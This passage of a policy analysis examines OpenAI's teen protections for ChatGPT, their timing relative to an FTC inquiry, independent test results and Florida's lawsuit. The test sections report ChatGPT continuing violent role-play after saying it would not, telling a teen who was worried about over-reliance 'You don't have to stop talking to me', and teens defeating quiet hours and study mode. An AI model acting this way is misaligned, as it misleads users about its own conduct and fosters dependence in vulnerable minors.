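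OpenAI reported in autumn 2025 that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. In May 2026, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described further training to help ChatGPT notice warning signs that build up gradually. OpenAI wrote that safe responses improved by 50% in simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

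The same work introduced safety summaries, which are short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can consider them in later chats. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether users can read or correct them. If it keeps these notes on American users, specification 22 should cover them.

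### Privacy and adult freedom

In a post on 16 September 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI's commitments to privacy, users' freedom and protecting teens conflict with one another. OpenAI wants the law to protect adults' conversations with AI as it protects those with a doctor or lawyer, but it puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens.

Altman gave the example of a user who asks for help with a short story that depicts a suicide. He said ChatGPT should help an adult write it but should not discuss suicide with a teen, even in fiction. This rule denies help to teenagers who sincerely want to write such a story, but OpenAI accepts that because a teen in danger could present a real question as fiction.

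Teens also give up some privacy. OpenAI staff they don't know may review a case that its systems flag, and a parent may then learn that the teen is in distress. To limit what the parent learns, OpenAI does not share the transcript. It admits that some alerts will be false alarms, but argues that alerting a parent unnecessarily is better than staying silent. The argument is strongest where the parent can help. A teen who fears a parent's reaction might stop confiding in ChatGPT, or unlink the account and so end the alerts.

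OpenAI sometimes asks adults to prove their age. Altman called asking for ID a privacy compromise but "a worthy tradeoff". Adults who prefer not to can keep using ChatGPT with the teen restrictions.

### Whether the inquiry caused these measures

The order letters are dated 10 September 2025. OpenAI had already announced parental controls by then, but its other main measures came later.

| Measure | Announced | Launched |
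|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | 26 August 2025 (15 days before the orders) | 29 September 2025 |
| Quiet hours | 16 September 2025 (6 days after) | 29 September 2025 |
| Age prediction | 16 September 2025 (6 days after) | 20 January 2026 |
| Under-18 principles | 18 December 2025 (99 days after) | 18 December 2025 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 (11 months after) | 18 August 2026 |

On 2 September, before the FTC issued its orders, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), and it kept to that schedule. The orders therefore cannot have caused the decision to offer the controls, and they do not seem to have sped up the launch. OpenAI might have expected some federal scrutiny, since Holyoak had been calling for a study since April, but nothing public links the controls to her campaign.

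The deaths and the lawsuits better explain the timing. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak sooner. It also said it had begun building family features earlier in the year, a claim outsiders cannot check. Meta also acted before the orders, announcing new limits on its chatbots' conversations with teens in early September, so OpenAI was not the only company already responding to public pressure.

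It is harder to tell what prompted OpenAI to announce age prediction. The company announced it in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) the day parents testified at a Senate hearing about ChatGPT's alleged danger to young users. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents from Altman about the risks to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). The hearing explains the announcement's date at least as well as the FTC's orders do. OpenAI also described the system as already in development, and the six days since the orders would have been very little time to conceive and start it.

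OpenAI also had a commercial reason to estimate users' ages. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and he told critics that OpenAI is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI needed a way to keep minors from this content, especially as several states had passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* called age verification a necessary first step for the plan.

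According to The Next Web, OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no launch date in early September. OpenAI kept age prediction and built ChatGPT for Teens on it, so adult content was probably not the only reason for age prediction, although OpenAI could still revive adult mode.

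State officials were involved from early on. OpenAI said it had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about parental controls, but it did not mention the FTC in any of the posts launching its teen protections. That omission is weak evidence about the inquiry's influence, because companies often avoid discussing an open inquiry. Fortune (2026) reported that several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026, two months before ChatGPT for Teens, as the company prepared to go public. According to Curi, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. The lawsuit came too late to explain any of the measures in the table, though the threat of one could have influenced them.

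The FTC study may still have influenced the later measures. A company that must describe its age checks and parental controls under oath has a reason to improve them before the agency publishes its findings. But OpenAI faced similar pressure from lawsuits, Congress and the states over the same months, and it is impossible to tell from the public dates how much each contributed.

Unless FTC staff narrowed the order, internal records in OpenAI's special report may show when the company approved parental controls and age prediction, and what reasons its employees gave at the time.

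## How the protections did in tests, and what the law could make of it

OpenAI's internal test results are not public, so outsiders have to open accounts to test the protections themselves. The most detailed assessment is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, whose results Bonifacic reported. On 7 October 2026, the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teens off the product until independent tests show that its safety features work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, described the same tests for general readers on behalf of the institute, so his article is not a second study.

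### How the institute tested ChatGPT

The institute had just finished one round of tests when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. It ran a second round from 25 August to 28 September, using the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. It sent more than 4,000 prompts across the two rounds, about half of them before the launch. The stated age was 13 to 17 on most accounts and 19 on several.

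Before the mental health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 prompts and chose 201 that should lead ChatGPT to point the teen to crisis help, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing the answers.

The institute acknowledges that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the launch, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. The testers were posing as teens, all from the San Francisco Bay Area, and the institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. Its percentages are based on ChatGPT's answers to chosen prompts, so they do not show how often real teens get a bad answer.

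The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The institute says it has complete editorial independence. In January 2026 Common Sense Media also announced that it was working with OpenAI on a youth AI safety measure. Ties to OpenAI would be more likely to soften the institute's verdict than to harden it, though money from a competitor could harden it.

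### Age prediction

Testers used the adult-registered accounts to see whether OpenAI would notice a teen who had lied about their age. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on topics like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teen version.

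This is good evidence that a teen can spend a week in the adult version even after stating their age, though it does not show what share of teens the system misses. OpenAI's model relies partly on use over time, so it might have identified these accounts as teens' later. But OpenAI says it applies the teen protections when in doubt, and a user who claims to be both 19 and 13 seems to clearly qualify. The institute asked OpenAI to say how quickly the protections should start.

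### Parental alerts

To find out what sets off an alert, testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and posed as teens in crisis. Some described suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and others eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit about the danger from the first few exchanges. The parents' accounts received no alerts, either within OpenAI's stated one-hour target or later.

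Four alerts did arrive during the institute's broader tests. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject, but neither showed the parent when the conversation had taken place.

The institute says the four alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. It concluded that alerts seem to depend more on that history than on how severe a teen's messages are. After reviewing a draft, OpenAI attributed the pattern to a requirement that a parent's and a teen's accounts be linked for about three hours before alerts can start, which it has since added to its help page. The institute then found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. Fowler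 wrote that the testers "saw failures well beyond that window".

The three-hour wait cannot explain the missing alerts on the accounts with older links, but the institute did not say how many of those there were. Its own theory also has problems. An alert that came three hours after the first crisis-level message cannot have depended on weeks of such messages, though milder conversations may have come earlier. The institute dates one of the later alerts to 28 August, three days after its second round of tests began. Unless testers had already been using that account, it had only a few days of history.

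OpenAI announced its eating disorder alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, according to the institute, so no test conversation before that date could have triggered one.

A better test would use an account that a parent linked months ago and the teen has used only for homework. The tester would then disclose a crisis once. The institute suspects that such a teen would be no better protected than one with a new account, but it did not run this test. Its results show that a parent who has just linked accounts should not count on an alert that day.

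### Crisis referrals

ChatGPT became less likely to name specific sources of help after the launch and more likely to tell the teen to talk to a trusted adult. The table shows the institute's results for the 201 prompts that called for crisis help.

| What ChatGPT's answer did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
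| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline claim that ChatGPT missed "more than one in four" warranted referrals comes from the fourth row. After the launch, 26% of answers offered none of the three kinds of help, which do not include a suggestion to talk to a parent or teacher. The hotline figure is much lower than the overall referral rate because an answer that names a psychiatrist but no hotline still counts as a referral.

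The overall miss rate was already 23% before the launch. On 201 prompts, the three-point change amounts to about six answers, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotline mentions is about 20 answers, which is harder to dismiss as chance. The average number of kinds of help per answer (the sum of the first three rows) fell from 1.47 to 1.18. Most teens who got a referral before would still get one, but with fewer options.

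Results also varied more by subject than the averages show. On suicide and self-harm, hotline mentions fell from 88% to 77%, while the share of answers with any referral stayed at 88%, below the institute's 95% threshold. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT offered crisis resources in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) where none were called for, which could teach teens to ignore them.

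Clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old with an eating disorder hide her behaviour from her mother, and repeatedly told her to see a pediatrician. But its answers to the same mental health prompts became harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. It also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every answer to a crisis prompt included a question, often to check whether the teen was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did.

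### Role-play, attachment and time limits

The ban on sexual role-play worked best. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in the institute's test set, before and after the launch. It was less consistent when testers only implied a relationship, and it answered "Are you cheating on me?" as a partner would. It also continued violent scenes after saying it would not, although the under-18 principles forbid first-person violent role-play.

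The launch seems to have changed little about how ChatGPT handles emotional dependence. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship and development on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and the answers were mostly the same as before. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply seems to break the under-18 principles.

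Teens could get around both kinds of scheduled limit. Changing the device's time zone defeated quiet hours. A tester could leave study mode during study hours just by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. With study mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of 80 runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in every run. In study mode, a pop-up often offered a "Show me the answer" option, which OpenAI defends as giving teens agency over how they learn.

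Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions split across several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time a teen spends on ChatGPT.

### Earlier tests

In the summer of 2025, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teens, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. In October, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, Common Sense Media (2025) rated it "high risk". The worse rating does not prove that ChatGPT became more dangerous, because the organisation has since expanded its tests.

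A November 2025 assessment by Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit messages about suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions. The 2026 results fit this pattern, since ChatGPT made some kind of referral more often for prompts about suicide and self-harm than across all 201 crisis prompts.

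The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites two tests by other researchers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT typically gave researchers posing as teens a brief warning, then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. In the institute's 2026 tests, ChatGPT did not generally provide such plans. That suggests an improvement, though the two groups used different prompts.

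The psychiatrist Andrew Clark published the other test in *JMIR Mental Health*, a peer-reviewed journal, also in August 2025. He presented chatbots with risky proposals from fictional teens. In 90% of cases, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without human contact. The figure covers a group of chatbots, so it is not ChatGPT's own failure rate. Both tests predate the parental controls, so they can't show whether those controls work.

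### Deception and unfairness

The FTC would have to show that OpenAI's conduct was deceptive or unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Evidence that a safety feature often fails does not automatically prove either, and the two tests require different evidence.

The FTC considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product (FTC (2016), restating its 1983 policy). When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's point of view, so it would judge claims about parental alerts from the point of view of parents.

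A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. A company can therefore act unfairly without saying anything false.

### Applying the deception test to parental alerts

OpenAI says linked parents can receive "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". The FTC has made no finding that this wording is deceptive, and in June 2026 Ferguson still described enforcement as something to consider once the agency understood the market. To prove deception, the FTC would need to show four things.

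**OpenAI made a claim or left something out.** The claim is public. OpenAI may also have left out the three-hour wait, which it added to its help page only after the institute's tests. Engineering records and dated drafts of the page would show when the wait began and when staff knew about it.

**Reasonable parents would take the wording to promise more than OpenAI delivers.** This is the hardest premise to judge from outside because "limited high-risk situations" has two natural readings. A parent could take it to mean that OpenAI sends alerts only when the risk is high, and so expect one if a child describes a suicide plan. Or the parent could think OpenAI sends alerts in only some high-risk situations, which promises much less. OpenAI's user research with parents, and complaints from parents who expected an alert, would show which reading is common.

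**The alerts fall short of what parents understood.** The institute's tests support this premise for new accounts, but they included too few established accounts to settle it. The FTC would need OpenAI's records of how many serious conversations its systems flagged on linked accounts, how many of those human reviewers confirmed, and how long alerts took to reach parents. It would also need an estimate of how many serious conversations the systems missed. If OpenAI reliably catches serious cases once accounts have been linked for a few hours, most of the argument fails.

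**The difference matters to parents' decisions.** A parent who knew that alerts would not work on the first evening might supervise the child more closely or delay access. OpenAI's research on why parents link accounts, or any test of how wording affected sign-ups, could confirm this. This premise is probably the easiest to prove, because the claim concerns a child's physical safety.

The word "limited" gives OpenAI a good defence against a broad claim that its alerts are unreliable. It is a weaker defence for the missing three-hour warning, because a parent would take "limited" to mean that some situations don't qualify and would not guess that none do on a newly linked account. OpenAI announced eating disorder alerts before switching them on, which raises a similar problem, though it could argue that it had only said it was adding them. Release records and the exact wording of the announcement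 would largely settle that point.

The alert tests do not prove injury, so for an unfairness case the FTC would have to connect the way ChatGPT works to actual or likely harm, perhaps through incident reports and complaints. It would also have to show that families could not reasonably avoid the harm. OpenAI could answer that parents can refuse permission or supervise their children, but that argument is less convincing when a teen opens an account without telling their parents. The FTC would then have to weigh the harm against ChatGPT's benefits, including help that some teens in distress might not seek elsewhere.

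### Whether to sue or study first

Ferguson wants to finish learning about chatbots before bringing cases. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. He plans to use existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising rather than new legal theories for chatbots. The FTC's recent AI cases follow that approach, including one against Workado over the claimed accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text and one against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer". A case about parental alerts would also fit, since the FTC would be comparing a company's claim with what its product does.

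The best argument for waiting is that the FTC does not yet know what parents expect or how ChatGPT compares with its rivals. A lawsuit based on a few accounts could fail if OpenAI's full records show better results. A study can also help legislators, who Ferguson says have had to rely mainly on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. More than 35 states have introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, so better evidence could influence many laws. The drawback of waiting is that teens keep using ChatGPT in the meantime.

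Ferguson is generally willing to sue. In an interview about privacy law, he told MLex (2026) that people would have "a hard time keeping up" with the FTC's cases in the second half of 2026.

The best argument for Meador's readiness to act on a targeted inquiry is that some questions do not require a study of the whole industry. The FTC could investigate the wording on parental alerts with a fairly small set of OpenAI's records, and correct a misleading claim before the larger report is ready. But it is hard to decide when the evidence justifies a separate inquiry, and if the FTC moves too quickly, companies may answer future studies more defensively.

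Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman in state court on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The state is seeking civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Ferguson said he respected the decision to sue.

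The deception claims go beyond the alert wording. Florida objects to OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and argues that ChatGPT can lead to self-harm and addiction. It also complains that parents get alerts only if they link accounts, and then only in limited situations. OpenAI discloses both conditions, so this is a criticism of the design. Florida also alleges that OpenAI had taken no steps to prevent minors from using ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the age prediction that the company had been rolling out for months by June 2026.

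A lawsuit can still do more than a study, because a court can order changes, award penalties and require OpenAI to hand over evidence about specific harms. If Florida is right that children are being injured now, waiting for a report in 2027 would be hard to justify. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Uthmeier asked in September for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails. That would go much further than correcting a misleading statement, and it would also cut off teens who use ChatGPT safely.

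Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported that a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court in September. In separate lawsuits over a Florida shooting, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If Florida's courts accept that argument, the state's defective design claim would be at risk, but its consumer protection claims could survive because the state law covers services as well as goods.

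If Florida's suit reaches trial, it could also make public some records that the FTC must keep confidential.
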